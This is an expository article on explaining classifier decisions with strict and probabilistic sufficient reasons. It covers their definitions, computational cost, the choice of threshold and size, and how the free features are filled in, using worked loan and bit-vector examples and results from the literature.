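# Probabilistic sufficient reasons: explaining a classifier's decision with a small tolerated failure rate

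## Strict sufficient reasons and what they cost

A classifier is a program that takes a list of input features, such as the entries on a loan application or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns one of a fixed number of classes. Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, and a person can't tell from their thousands or millions of internal weights why one applicant got a loan and another did not. A sufficient reason is one way to explain such a decision. It is a subset of the features whose values were enough to determine the decision, whatever the rest of the application contained. The strict form requires the decision to be the same for every possible input with those values. Strict reasons take a lot of computation to certify and tend to include many features, so researchers have also developed a probabilistic form, which accepts a subset if the decision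 stays the same in, say, 95% of the ways to fill in the other features.

### A loan with two reasons

Suppose a bank's classifier uses three yes-or-no features: a guarantor, a steady income and a clean repayment record. It approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a steady income and a clean record. An applicant with all three gets the loan and wants to know why.

A *completion* of a set of features is an input that keeps those features at their original values and gives the remaining ones, the *free* features, any values. A *strict sufficient reason* is a set of features whose completions all receive the original decision. The set {guarantor} is one, because it leaves two features free and the bank approves all four completions. Steady income alone is not, because the bank rejects the completion with no guarantor and a bad record, but steady income and a clean record together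 are.

The applicant therefore has two strict reasons of different sizes. The set {income, record} is *subset-minimal*, meaning that no proper subset of it is also a strict reason. The set {guarantor} is *minimum*, meaning that no strict reason has fewer features. A minimum reason is always subset-minimal, but the reverse can fail, as {income, record} shows. The whole application is also a strict reason, but a trivial one that explains nothing. Strict reasons are also called abductive explanations, or prime-implicant explanations when they are subset-minimal.

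*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) illustrates the purpose of strictness with two friends who compare letters from the same bank. One was turned down because of an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000, and the other was approved for exactly the same reasons. Strict reasons rule this out, because two applicants who share all the values in a strict reason are completions of each other and so must receive the same decision. Explanation methods without a guarantee can produce such clashes, and the paper cites tests in which they occurred with a frequency of up to 99.7% for some datasets and models.

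### Checking a reason by looking for a counterexample

Write *v* for the original input, *c* for its decision and *f* for the classifier. A set *S* is a strict reason when

for every input *x*: if *xᵢ = vᵢ* for all *i* in *S*, then *f(x) = c*.

A realistic classifier has too many possible inputs to check one by one. Instead, an automated solver can search for a counterexample, which is an input *x* that agrees with *v* on *S* but has *f(x) ≠ c*. The user translates the classifier into constraints, adds the fixed values and the requirement that the decision differ from *c*, and runs the solver. *S* is a strict reason if the solver proves that no such *x* exists, and is not one if the solver finds one.

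Marques-Silva and Ignatiev explain the output of a network with two binary inputs. The network outputs 1 when max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) is above zero, which is equivalent to "x₁ or x₂". For the input (1, 0), the output is 1. If the first feature can vary, the input can become (0, 0), where the sum is −0.5 and the output drops to 0, so the reason must include the first feature. If only the second feature can vary, the input can become (1, 1), where the sum is 1.5 and the output remains 1, so the reason is {x₁}.

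This procedure works for any number of features. It starts with all of them, goes through them in some order, and drops a feature whenever the solver proves that the set without it is still a strict reason. One pass is enough because every superset of a strict reason is also a strict reason, since fixing more features only removes completions. Suppose the pass kept feature *i* because the set at that moment was not a strict reason without it. Later deletions only shrink the set, so if the final set were a strict reason without *i*, the earlier, larger set would have been one too, which contradicts the test. So no single feature can be removed from the final set, and by the same superset property, no group can either.

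The result depends on the order of deletion. In the loan example, trying to delete the guarantor first leaves {income, record}, while trying to delete income first leaves {guarantor}. Deletion guarantees a subset-minimal reason but does not limit how much larger it can be than a minimum-size one.

### Why the sets grow

Suppose the bank adds ten fields to its form, each holding a three-digit code, and the classifier declines any application with the code 999 in one of these fields. The successful applicant has no such code. The guarantor alone is no longer a strict reason, because a completion may put 999 in any of the new fields. A strict reason must now include all ten fields too, so the minimum reason grows from one feature to eleven. If the codes are drawn independently and uniformly at random, 0.999¹⁰ of the completions of {guarantor}, or about 99%, still end in approval, so the ten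 extra features serve only to rule out the remaining 1%.

A milder version of this occurs with real credit data. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, trained a classifier on the HELOC dataset of applications for home-equity credit lines. In one of their cases, small changes in either of two features can flip a positive decision, although a user could easily conclude that a third feature settles it alone. Sampling a few nearby values can miss the narrow dip where the flip occurs, but a solver finds it, so the extra feature is included in the reason.

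In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) describe a common criticism of strict reasons, which is that they can become too large to be informative because they must hold over the entire input domain.

### The cost in theory

For neural networks, deciding whether a flipping completion exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP when a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer. Here the evidence is the flipping completion itself, which can be checked by running the classifier on it. Checking a strict reason means deciding whether no flipping completion exists, which puts the problem in the class coNP. A flipping completion is now quick evidence for a "no", but no such evidence is known in general for a "yes", and every known method can take time exponential in the size of the network. In practice, solvers do much better than the worst case on small networks,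 but much less well on large ones.

Finding a minimum reason is harder still. Bassan, Huang and Katz credit Barceló and colleagues (2020) with proving that the task is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all responses, something holds?" Here the choice is a set of at most *k* features and the responses are its completions. A proposed solution to an NP problem can be checked in polynomial time, but checking whether a proposed set of features is sufficient is itself a coNP problem. Even for a single decision tree, finding a minimum reason is NP-hard, though a subset-minimal one can be found in polynomial time.

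Additive networks, in which each feature passes through its own small network and the classifier sums the results, avoid the Σ₂ᵖ-hardness of finding a minimum reason. A solver can work out separately how far each feature could push the score towards the other decision. The method then frees features in order of increasing push for as long as their total push stays within the margin of the original score. The features still fixed form a minimum reason. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that Σ₂ᵖ-hardness returns once the summands may each depend on some fixed number of features together. They also gave an efficient method for cases where the interacting features fall into small separate groups.

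That method makes it possible to compare minimum reasons with the ones that deletion finds, which is otherwise hard to do. On HELOC, which has 22 features, minimum reasons averaged 21% of the features, or between four and five, and took 12 minutes each to find. Reasons found by deletion in a fixed order averaged 55%, or about twelve features, and took 50 minutes. On the German Credit data, which has 20 features, the averages were 31% for minimum reasons and 66% for deletion. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev wrote in 2022 that experiments showed no significant gain from using minimum rather than subset-minimal reasons. The newer results suggest that the gain can be large, at least for this family of networks.

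### Sizes and running times

VeriX, a tool from 2023, brought the deletion procedure to image classifiers. It makes one solver query per feature (*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, 2025), so a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit takes 784 queries. Its successor VeriX+ tests blocks of features together and splits a block only when the test fails.

Later work focuses on making each query faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses abstraction-refinement, a technique from software and hardware verification. The program merges neurons that behave alike, which yields a smaller network whose outputs are ranges wide enough to cover everything the original could produce. If the range for the original class lies wholly above the others, the set is a strict reason for the full network too. If the ranges overlap, the program extracts a candidate counterexample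 and runs it through the full network. If the class changes there, the feature being tested has to stay in the set. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In a toy case from the paper, fixing one feature out of three is enough in the full network, but the smaller network gives overlapping ranges of 17 to 59 for the winning class and 4 to 28 for its rival. After one refinement the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap, so the feature is confirmed as a strict reason.

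On traffic signs, this cut the average time per image from 6.5 to 2.8 hours. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses conservative bounds to free whole batches of pixels at once, but some pixels in the result may be unnecessary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reuses work from one query in the next. The table gives averages per image; pixel values conventionally run from 0 to 1.

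| Work | Classifier | Change allowed per pixel | Size of the reason | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits, 20 hidden neurons | 0.1 | 71 of 784 pixels | 21 seconds (3 minutes with one query per pixel) |
| Bassan and colleagues | Traffic signs, convolutional network | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 pixels at a limit of 10,000 seconds | 2.8 hours to finish |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Small photographs, small residual network | 2/255 | about 548 of 1,024 pixels | 32 minutes |
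| De Palma and colleagues | Digits, about 230,000 neurons | 0.25 | 452 of 784 pixels | 4 hours |

On the residual network in the third row, VeriX+ with an exact solver consistently ran out of time or memory.

The length in the last row reflects the limits of verification at least as much as anything in the classifier. De Palma and colleagues gave the solver 60 seconds per query and added the pixel to the reason whenever a query timed out. On the three digits they averaged over, the solver found no completion that flipped the decision, so timeouts account for all 452 pixels. The set is still a valid strict reason within the allowed change, but it may be far from subset-minimal. Their remedy is to leave pixels whose queries time out free and report them separately, which produced 207 pixels with a confirmed flip and 249 undecided ones in a little over an hour.

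The allowed change, shown in the third column, matters just as much. The definition above lets a free feature take any value, but most of these certificates let it move only slightly from its original value, by a hundredth of the brightness scale for the traffic signs. The guarantee then covers only near-copies of the image, and changing a pixel outside the reason from black to white could still flip the decision. Wider ranges make reasons longer. When Refaeli and colleagues let the features in a heart-disease dataset vary over their whole observed range instead of a small interval, deletion kept 54% of the 13 features, up from 27%. The full range is mostly infeasible for larger image networks. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports running VeriX with the allowed change set to 100% on networks with 200 neurons per hidden layer,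 where it failed on most of the image tasks but did well on medical data.

### Do people need short reasons?

The case for shrinking these sets, by better algorithms or by a weaker requirement, is that people can read a short reason and cannot read a long one. Researchers in the field mostly treat this as a premise. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev appeal to Occam's razor, and to a fictional branch manager, Mrs. Long, whose loan applicants complain about needlessly long explanations. Boumazouza and colleagues give a more technical argument: since every strict reason is fully faithful to the classifier, size is the only thing left by which to compare two of them. Refaeli and colleagues describe a patient for whom deletion returned eight features and their own method five, and they remark that the longer list presents a clinician with more factors than the prediction requires. This is an illustration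 and not an experiment with clinicians. (The five are also a minimum only under a more demanding notion of sufficiency, so an even shorter strict reason might exist.)

Bassan, Huang and Katz call the link between small size and interpretability a "well-established principle". The user evidence they cite shows that people predict a model's behaviour better from condition-like explanations than from lists of additive importance scores. This supports sufficient reasons as a format, but does not measure how a reader's understanding changes when a reason shrinks from eight features to five. No experiment seems necessary at the extremes, since a reader learns little about why the network chose a particular digit from a highlighted region of 452 pixels out of 784. For the lists of five to fifteen features typical of loan and medical data, brevity plausibly helps, but the evidence offered for this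 is thin.

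## Stating the relaxed requirement

When the bank added ten code fields to its form, {guarantor} stopped being a strict reason, although about 99% of its completions still ended in approval. That percentage is the set's *precision*, the probability that a random completion of the set receives the original decision. A set meets the probabilistic requirement if its precision is at least δ, a threshold the user picks, such as 0.95.

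Let *v* again be the original input and *f* the classifier, and let *z* be a random input. A set *S* is a *δ-sufficient reason* for the decision *f(v)* when

Pr( *f(z) = f(v)* given that *zᵢ = vᵢ* for all *i* in *S* ) ≥ δ.

The condition after "given that" restricts the probability to completions of *S*. The probability also depends on how the free features get their values. The examples here use the simplest rule, which makes all completions equally likely, so precision is the fraction of completions that receive the original decision. The *failure rate* is one minus the precision. At δ = 1 no completion may fail, so the definition reduces to that of a strict reason.

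Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, use a loan approval to illustrate how relaxing the requirement could shorten an explanation. A strict reason might have to fix six conditions, including the applicant's citizenship, account age and length of employment. Income and debt-to-income ratio alone might have a precision of 0.98. The applicant would then read two conditions instead of six, but the bank would refuse 2% of the applicants who meet both.

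Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin stated the definition in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), for functions with yes-or-no inputs and equally likely completions. The journal version, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021), gives two reasons for relaxing the strict form. First, an attacker can often change a network's decision by altering a small region of a picture, so a strict reason has to cover most of the picture, however small the object in it. Second, popular explanation tools already took the relaxed approach. They randomised the features outside a candidate set and estimated how much the output changed, but nobody had analysed the problem these tools were meant to solve.

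A δ-sufficient reason always exists when inputs have a fixed list of features, because the whole input has only itself as a completion and so has precision 1. One may not exist for texts and molecules, where an explanation is a fragment and one input can be part of another. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of "great", a positive review that is also part of the negative review "not great", so even the complete text "great" does not guarantee a positive label. They found such pairs in nine of the ten molecule, protein, peptide and sentiment datasets they examined.

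### When the empty set is good enough

Suppose a classifier has ten binary features and returns 1 when at least three of them are 1. In the input to explain, all ten features are 1. A strict reason needs three features, and any three are enough.

If the explanation fixes only two features, a completion fails when all eight free features are 0, which happens in 1 of 256 cases. With one feature fixed, a completion fails when at most one of the nine free features is 1. One completion has no 1s among the free features and nine have exactly one, so 10 of the 512 completions fail. With nothing fixed, an input fails when it has at most two 1s, which is true of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 inputs.

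| Features fixed | Completions | Failures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 256 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 512 | 10 | 0.980 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 56 | 0.945 |

A sufficient reason therefore needs two features at δ = 0.99 and one at δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.94, the empty set is a valid sufficient reason, even though it contains no information about this input, because the classifier returns 1 for nearly every input.

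So a threshold means little until one knows the precision of the empty set. Here that precision is already 0.945, so a threshold of 0.95 is only slightly more demanding than fixing no features. The single feature that satisfies δ = 0.95 reduces the failure rate from 5.5% to 2.0%, a real but modest improvement. The choice of feature is arbitrary, since any of the ten would do equally well.

The same threshold can be very strict for the opposite decision. When all ten features are 0, the classifier returns 0, and the empty set has a precision of only 0.055. With seven features fixed at 0, a completion fails if the three free ones are all 1, so the precision is 7/8, still below 0.95. The explanation therefore has to fix eight features, as many as a strict reason needs, whereas one feature was enough for the other decision.

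Empty explanations also occur in real data. In *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) explained the decisions of decision trees on several public datasets. On ann-thyroid, which has 21 features, strict reasons averaged 3.9 features. When the researchers tolerated an error of 5%, the average fell to 0.1 features, with a precision of 95.2%. Their requirement differs from the one above, but the two coincide for the empty set. Izza and colleagues count the shorter lengths as an improvement, but an average of 0.1 means that the great majority of these explanations had no features.

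A short explanation can also meet a high threshold. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, describe a classifier that adds up 1,000 weighted yes-or-no features and returns 1 if the total is at least 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and each of the others has weight 1, and the input to explain has them all at 1. A minimum strict reason consists of the first feature and 250 others. The empty set has a precision of about one half, since no input can reach 1,250 without the first feature. Fixing the first feature alone raises the precision above 0.999999, because about half of the 999 free features will be 1 in a typical completion and only 250 need to be. The relaxed definition works best in cases like this, where the other 250 features in the strict reason only rule out completions that almost never occur.

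### Adding a feature can lower the precision

Adding a feature to a set can lower its precision, even though a strict reason remains a strict reason when a feature is added.

A classifier on three bits returns 0 on the three inputs with exactly two 1s and returns 1 on the other five. The input to explain is 111.

| Features fixed | Completions | Receive 1 | Receive 0 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
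| none | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5/8 |
| any one | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| any two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Fixing one feature makes the explanation worse than fixing none. The two middle columns of counts show why. Fixing a bit at 1 removes four completions, three with the right decision and one with the wrong decision. Bounia and Koriche (2023), in *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization*, proved that adding a feature to the set never increases the number of failing completions. But the total number of completions also falls, so the failures can become a larger share of those that remain.

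In the three-bit case the drop comes from an interaction between features. A more common cause is a feature whose value counted against the decision. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel give the example of a linear classifier with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 that returns 1 when the total is at least 5. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) the total is 6. Fixing the first feature gives a precision of 1/2. Also fixing the third at 0 raises the precision to 7/8, because its negative weight can no longer reduce the total. Fixing the second at 0 instead lowers it to 3/8, because a 1 there would have increased the total. Similarly, if a successful loan applicant has one late payment, adding that fact to the explanation lowers its precision, because approval is less common among people with a late payment.

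Researchers have looked for versions of the requirement that avoid this behaviour. Izza and colleagues (2021) count failing completions as a share of all possible inputs instead of as a share of the set's completions. In the three-bit case, this figure falls from 3/8 to 2/8, 1/8 and 0 as features are added. But it no longer bounds the share of the set's completions that fail, which is the rate a reader cares about. At a tolerance of 1/8, any two of the three bits pass, although half of the pair's completions fail. If features are yes-or-no and all inputs are equally likely, only 1 input in 32 agrees with any given five values, so every set of five features passes at a tolerance of 5%, whatever the classifier does. On kddcup, one of their datasets, explanations at that tolerance had an average precision of 38.7%, although they measured precision with another tool's sampling method, which may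 partly explain the low figure.

Another solution, proposed by Bassan and colleagues in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, is to use a single feature set for the whole classifier and average its precision over randomly drawn inputs. They proved that this average never falls when a feature is added to the set. For the three-bit classifier, the average rises from 0.531 with nothing fixed to 0.563, 0.625 and 1 as the bits are fixed one at a time. Fixing the first bit lowers the precision for 111 from 5/8 to 1/2 but raises it for 000 from 5/8 to 3/4, and over all eight inputs the gains outweigh the losses. Averaging makes the computation much easier, but it is of little help to someone who wants to know about one decision, because adding a feature may lower the precision for that input.

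### How small the set should be

After choosing δ, a user must still specify how small the set must be. *Minimum* and *subset-minimal* mean the same as for strict reasons, except that the set is compared with other δ-sufficient reasons. The relaxed requirement also needs a weaker notion. A δ-sufficient reason is *locally minimal* if removing any single feature lowers the precision below δ. Every subset-minimal set is locally minimal.

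For strict reasons the converse also holds: every locally minimal set is subset-minimal, which is why one pass of deletions was enough. Below δ = 1 this can fail. In the three-bit case with δ = 5/8, the full set {1, 2, 3} is locally minimal because removing any one bit lowers the precision from 1 to 1/2. But it is not subset-minimal, because the empty set has a precision of exactly 5/8 and also passes. Someone who removes features one at a time and stops at the first failure would report all three bits, even though the empty set is enough. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) use a small tree with this pattern in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* to show that the usual deletion argument fails.

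For the same reason, subset-minimality takes more computation to confirm than local minimality. Confirming that a set of 20 features is locally minimal takes 20 precision calculations, one for each feature, while confirming by brute force that it is subset-minimal takes more than a million, one for each proper subset. Requiring only local minimality may make little difference in practice. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) report in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* that in earlier experiments with decision trees, 99.8% of the sets found by such an approximation were subset-minimal. That figure covers only decision trees, for which exact precision is easy to compute.

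As with strict reasons, a subset-minimal set need not be minimum. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva give an example with three features and a threshold of 0.7. Feature 3 alone has a precision of 0.7, which meets the threshold. Features 1 and 2 together also meet it, with 0.75, but neither does alone, with 0.6 and 0.5625 respectively. Both {3} and {1, 2} are therefore subset-minimal, but only {3} is minimum.

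The size of the smallest explanation can depend heavily on the exact value of δ. In this example, the third feature would no longer pass at a threshold of 0.71, and the smallest explanation would double in size. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a bank customer who asks for 95% would hardly mind getting 94.9997%, but would notice a longer explanation. They propose letting the threshold vary within a small interval around the requested value. The bank has reason to be stricter, because a precision just below the advertised one could mislead the customer and cause the bank legal trouble. It can guard against this by requesting a precision slightly above the one it intends to quote.

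### Fixing the size instead of the threshold

The user can instead set a budget of at most *k* features and ask for the set with the highest precision. Bounia and Koriche start from a budget, as do Koriche and colleagues, while Wäldchen and colleagues and Izza and colleagues mostly start from a threshold. Those who favor a budget cite the limits of human attention. Bounia and Koriche use the psychologist George Miller's figure of seven items, plus or minus two, and Koriche and colleagues cite later work that puts the limit at four or five when the items interact.

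A budget keeps an explanation short but can leave it unreliable, while a threshold keeps it reliable but can make it too long to read. For the ten-feature classifier, a budget of two features gives the all-ones input an explanation with a precision of 0.996. For the all-zeros input, the best two-feature explanation has a precision of only 37/256, or about 14%, so it is wrong for most inputs that match it. A threshold of 0.95 makes the all-zeros explanation reliable, but it then takes eight features. Whoever sets a budget should therefore report the precision reached, and whoever sets a threshold should check that the result is short enough to be worth showing.

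The wording "at most *k*" matters because precision can fall as features are added. For the three-bit input with *k* = 2, the best set is the empty one, which has precision 5/8, compared with 1/2 for every single bit and every pair. A program required to use exactly two features would return a worse explanation.

Both problems depend on whether there is a set of at most *k* features with precision at least δ. A program that could answer this quickly would solve both, by lowering *k* until the answer changes to "no" to find the smallest size, or raising δ until it does to find the highest precision. No fast method is known for neural networks.

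### Names and symbols in the literature

A set that meets this requirement has several names. It was originally called a "δ-relevant set" and is now commonly called a "δ-sufficient reason". Marques-Silva's group calls it a "weak probabilistic abductive explanation" and drops "weak" when the set is subset-minimal. "Precision" is also the usual term for the reliability of the rules in *Anchors*, a widely used heuristic that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018.

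The symbol δ is easier to misread. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) uses τ for the threshold and δ for the chance that the algorithm returns a worse set than guaranteed. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls a set of pixels "δ-sufficient" if the network, shown only those pixels, keeps at least a share δ of its original confidence. This tests a single masked image and involves no random completions.

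| Work | Name of the set | Precision required | Meaning of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wäldchen and colleagues | δ-relevant set | δ | threshold |
| Arenas and colleagues | δ-sufficient reason | δ | threshold |
| Izza and colleagues (2023) | weak probabilistic abductive explanation | *T* | not used |
| Bounia and Koriche | (1 − ε)-probable explanation | 1 − ε | not used |
| Koriche and Bounia | τ-relevant explanation | τ, averaged over inputs | algorithm's chance of error |
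| Izza and colleagues (2021) | Iδ-relevant set | none | tolerated failures as a share of all inputs |
| *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations* | δ-sufficient explanation | none | share of confidence kept |

The "sufficient explanations" that Khosravi and colleagues proposed in 2019 are a related notion with an implicit threshold. They require the classifier's average score over completions to stay on the original side of the cut-off. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that, for a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 and with equally likely completions, this requirement is essentially the same as setting δ = 1/2. At that threshold, the empty set is sufficient for every decision that the classifier gives to at least half of all inputs.

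## Choosing how the free features are filled in

The worked examples so far treated all completions as equally likely. The same classifier, input and feature set can have a very different precision under another distribution, so a precision quoted without its distribution means very little. The choice of distribution hardly matters for a strict reason, because a single failing completion disqualifies the set, however rare that completion is. When δ is below 1, whether the set qualifies depends on the total probability of its failing completions, which the distribution determines.

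### Two correlated features

Suppose a bank records whether each applicant has a permanent contract and whether they have a steady income. Its classifier approves everyone with a steady income and ignores the contract. The last 1,000 applicants break down as follows.

| | Steady income | No steady income |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent contract | 582 | 18 |
| No permanent contract | 118 | 282 |

An applicant with both a contract and a steady income gets the loan. To test {contract} as a reason, one fixes the contract and fills in the income, so the precision is the probability that the filled-in income is steady.

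| Completion distribution | Nothing fixed | Contract fixed | Income fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Independent, at observed frequencies | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Joint, as in the table of applicants | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1 |

At δ = 0.95, {contract} fails under the first two distributions and passes under the third, where 582 of the 600 contract holders have a steady income. An applicant who is told "you were approved because you have a permanent contract" learns something true about applicants, since 97% of contract holders get the loan, but may wrongly infer that the classifier uses contracts in its decision.

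### Filling in each feature separately

Uniform completions count every combination of free-feature values once, so the precision measures how often the decision stays the same across all of them. They require no data, and anyone with the classifier can reproduce the figure. But the weighting doesn't reflect how many people have each combination. If the income field accepts any amount up to 10 million, 99% of uniform completions have an income above 100,000, so the precision mostly measures how the bank treats people with high incomes.

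Drawing each free feature at its observed frequency removes that distortion, but it treats the features as independent, which Bassan and colleagues describe as a widely adopted assumption in research on explanations. The classifier is then tested on an imaginary population with the right shares of contracts, incomes and so on, but no connections between them. More generally, *Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 framework for methods that withhold features from a model, shows that some ways of filling in features implicitly assume a modified data distribution.

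The earlier loan example shows how much this can matter. The classifier declines an application with the code 999 in any of ten fields, and {guarantor} had a precision of 99% when all codes were equally likely. Suppose instead that 999 appears in each field for 1% of real applicants, whether or not they have a guarantor. Drawing each field independently at that frequency puts a 999 in almost 10% of completions, so the precision drops to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and {guarantor} fails at δ = 0.95. But if the same 1% of applicants have 999 in all ten fields, 99% of real applicants with a guarantor are approved, so {guarantor} passes when the fields are drawn together.

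### Impossible inputs

Independent draws also produce inputs that could never occur. If most of a digit image is filled in with uniformly random pixels, the result is static. About half the free pixels are white, whereas a real digit image is mostly black. The network was not trained on such images, so its output on them may have little to do with how it classifies digits. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) argues that, because of this mismatch, popular explanation tools can be over-confident and adversarial methods can fool them. For instance, a bank could hide how it treats real applicants by having its classifier behave differently on inputs that no real applicant would submit.

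In tables, the usual problem is that free features are filled in with impossible combinations of values. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses census records with separate fields for marital status and relationship to the household. In one example, the only subset-minimal strict reason for a prediction of high income consists of education, marital status, occupation and being a husband. The solver keeps marital status because it also checks unmarried husbands. Adding the rule "if husband, then married" excludes those cases, so education, occupation and being a husband are enough.

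Their program mines such rules from the training data and keeps only those that have no exceptions there. A rule can meet that standard by coincidence. For instance, their six-row example table contains only one service worker, who is separated, so the rule "if in service work, then separated" has no exceptions. They therefore report which rules an explanation relied on, so that a person can reject rules like this one. The rules also help in judging other tools. The estimated correctness of explanations from Anchors can rise considerably once the rules are used to exclude impossible counterexamples.

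Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the general definition. They treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so a set of features is a strict reason if every possible completion receives the original decision. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, "A was prescribed" can replace "A was prescribed and B was not". An existing solver can find these reasons if the user relabels all impossible inputs with the decision being explained. Labelling them with the opposite decision produces the longest reasons, because each reason must then also rule out the impossible inputs.

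Gorji and Rubin proved that constraints never make the shortest strict reason longer, although they can increase the number of reasons. One winning position in tic-tac-toe had 8 reasons without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both marks, and 46 when the players also had to take turns.

The guarantee about length does not hold for δ below 1. Suppose a set has four equally likely completions and one of them fails, so its precision is 3/4. If a constraint rules out one of the three agreeing completions, the precision drops to 2/3, and a set that passed at δ = 0.7 now needs another feature. Constraints also do not determine the weights, since they only exclude impossible inputs and do not show which of the remaining inputs are common or rare.

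A second difficulty for every method that respects dependencies is that a feature the classifier ignores can count as a reason for its decision. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that returns 1 exactly when the first of two features is 0, in a domain where the first feature must be 0 whenever the second is. For an input with both at 0, the second feature alone is a valid reason, because it guarantees that the first is 0. Cooper and Amgoud call such reasons superfluous, and discard a reason if another one applies to all the same possible inputs and more.

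The contract in the bank example is superfluous in a looser sense, but this filter would not remove it. The 18 contract holders without a steady income are covered by {contract} but not by {income}, so neither group contains the other. Containment of this kind becomes rare once a definition allows exceptions.

### Learning the joint distribution

Wang and colleagues set the weights by learning how the features occur together. Their model is a *probabilistic circuit*, which is structured so that a program can compute exactly how likely some values are given others. Completions drawn from it follow the learned correlations, so combinations that never occur in the data should be rare. Precision is then an estimate of how often the classifier would make the same decision for real cases that share the fixed values.

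Computing that precision exactly is still too hard in general, so Wang and colleagues optimise the *expected prediction*, the classifier's average score over the completions. For decision forests, a program can compute this average efficiently from the circuit. They look for a set of at most *k* features with the highest expected prediction and break ties by choosing the set whose values are most common. In the bank example with *k* = 1, this gives {income}, whose expected prediction is 1, ahead of {contract} at 0.97.

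The average score also reflects the classifier's confidence, which precision ignores: an approval at 0.51 and one at 0.99 count the same towards precision. But a high average can conceal many failures. If the cut-off is 0.5 and half the completions score 1 while the rest score 0.45, the average is a comfortable 0.725 and the precision is only one half. Wang and colleagues proved a bound that limits the damage. Write *T* for the cut-off, *U* for the highest score any completion can reach and *E* for the expected prediction. Failing completions score below *T* and the others at most *U*, so for a positive decision

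precision > (*E* − *T*) / (*U* − *T*).

With *T* = 0.5 and *U* = 1, an average of 0.9 guarantees a precision above 0.8, and guaranteeing 0.95 requires an average of 0.975.

One test of the method used a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s, with precision estimated from 10,000 completions drawn from the circuit. Explanations that Anchors produced at a threshold of 0.95 had an average precision of only 0.66. The method's explanations averaged 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 when limited to ten pixels. On census data with 11 features, strict reasons averaged 4.3 features, while two features were enough for an average precision of 0.95. The standard deviation of that precision was 0.08, so a fair number of the individual two-feature explanations must have fallen short of 0.95.

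Wang and colleagues call Anchors over-confident because of the 0.66, but part of the gap may come from the change of distribution, since Anchors estimates precision on completions it generates itself. On the census data, its explanations reached 0.98 under the learned distribution. But a mismatch between distributions can't fully explain the imprecision. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors both on training data and on uniformly drawn samples, and found the explanations imprecise in both cases when judged on the assumption that every input is possible.

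A learned distribution can mislead when a combination of values is rare. The model has plenty of data for common combinations, but its estimates for rare ones mostly reflect the assumptions built into it.

### Using the rows of a dataset

It is simpler to skip the model and count. One takes the rows of a dataset that match the fixed values, runs the classifier on them and reports the share that receive the original decision. Bassan and colleagues describe such a dataset as a practical proxy for the true distribution, and it preserves whatever dependencies the rows contain. Every completion is also a real case. (The choice of distribution affects how hard it is to find a smallest set, too.)

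However, the number of matching rows falls quickly as more values are fixed. In a dataset of 10,000 rows with 20 independent, evenly split yes-or-no features, about 312 rows match when five values are fixed, and about ten rows match when ten are fixed. With 14 fixed values, the expected number is below one. If the applicant's own row is in the dataset, it may be the only match, and the precision is then 1 out of 1, whatever the classifier predicts for other inputs. If it isn't, there may be no match, and the precision is undefined.

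Ten rows are not much better than one for estimating precision. The estimate can only be a multiple of 0.1, so δ = 0.95 requires all ten rows to agree. A set with a true precision of 0.8 passes this test about 11% of the time. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten features out of 20, so a search through them is likely to find many sets that pass by luck.

Cooper and Amgoud give an example of a classifier that returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are. Only two of the six rows in their dataset have feature 1 set to 1, and both also have feature 2 set to 1. Fixing only feature 1 at 1 therefore gives a precision of 1 on the dataset, but only 5/8 under uniform completions. It is impossible to tell from the dataset alone whether feature 1 can be 1 when feature 2 is 0, or whether six rows are too few to include that combination.

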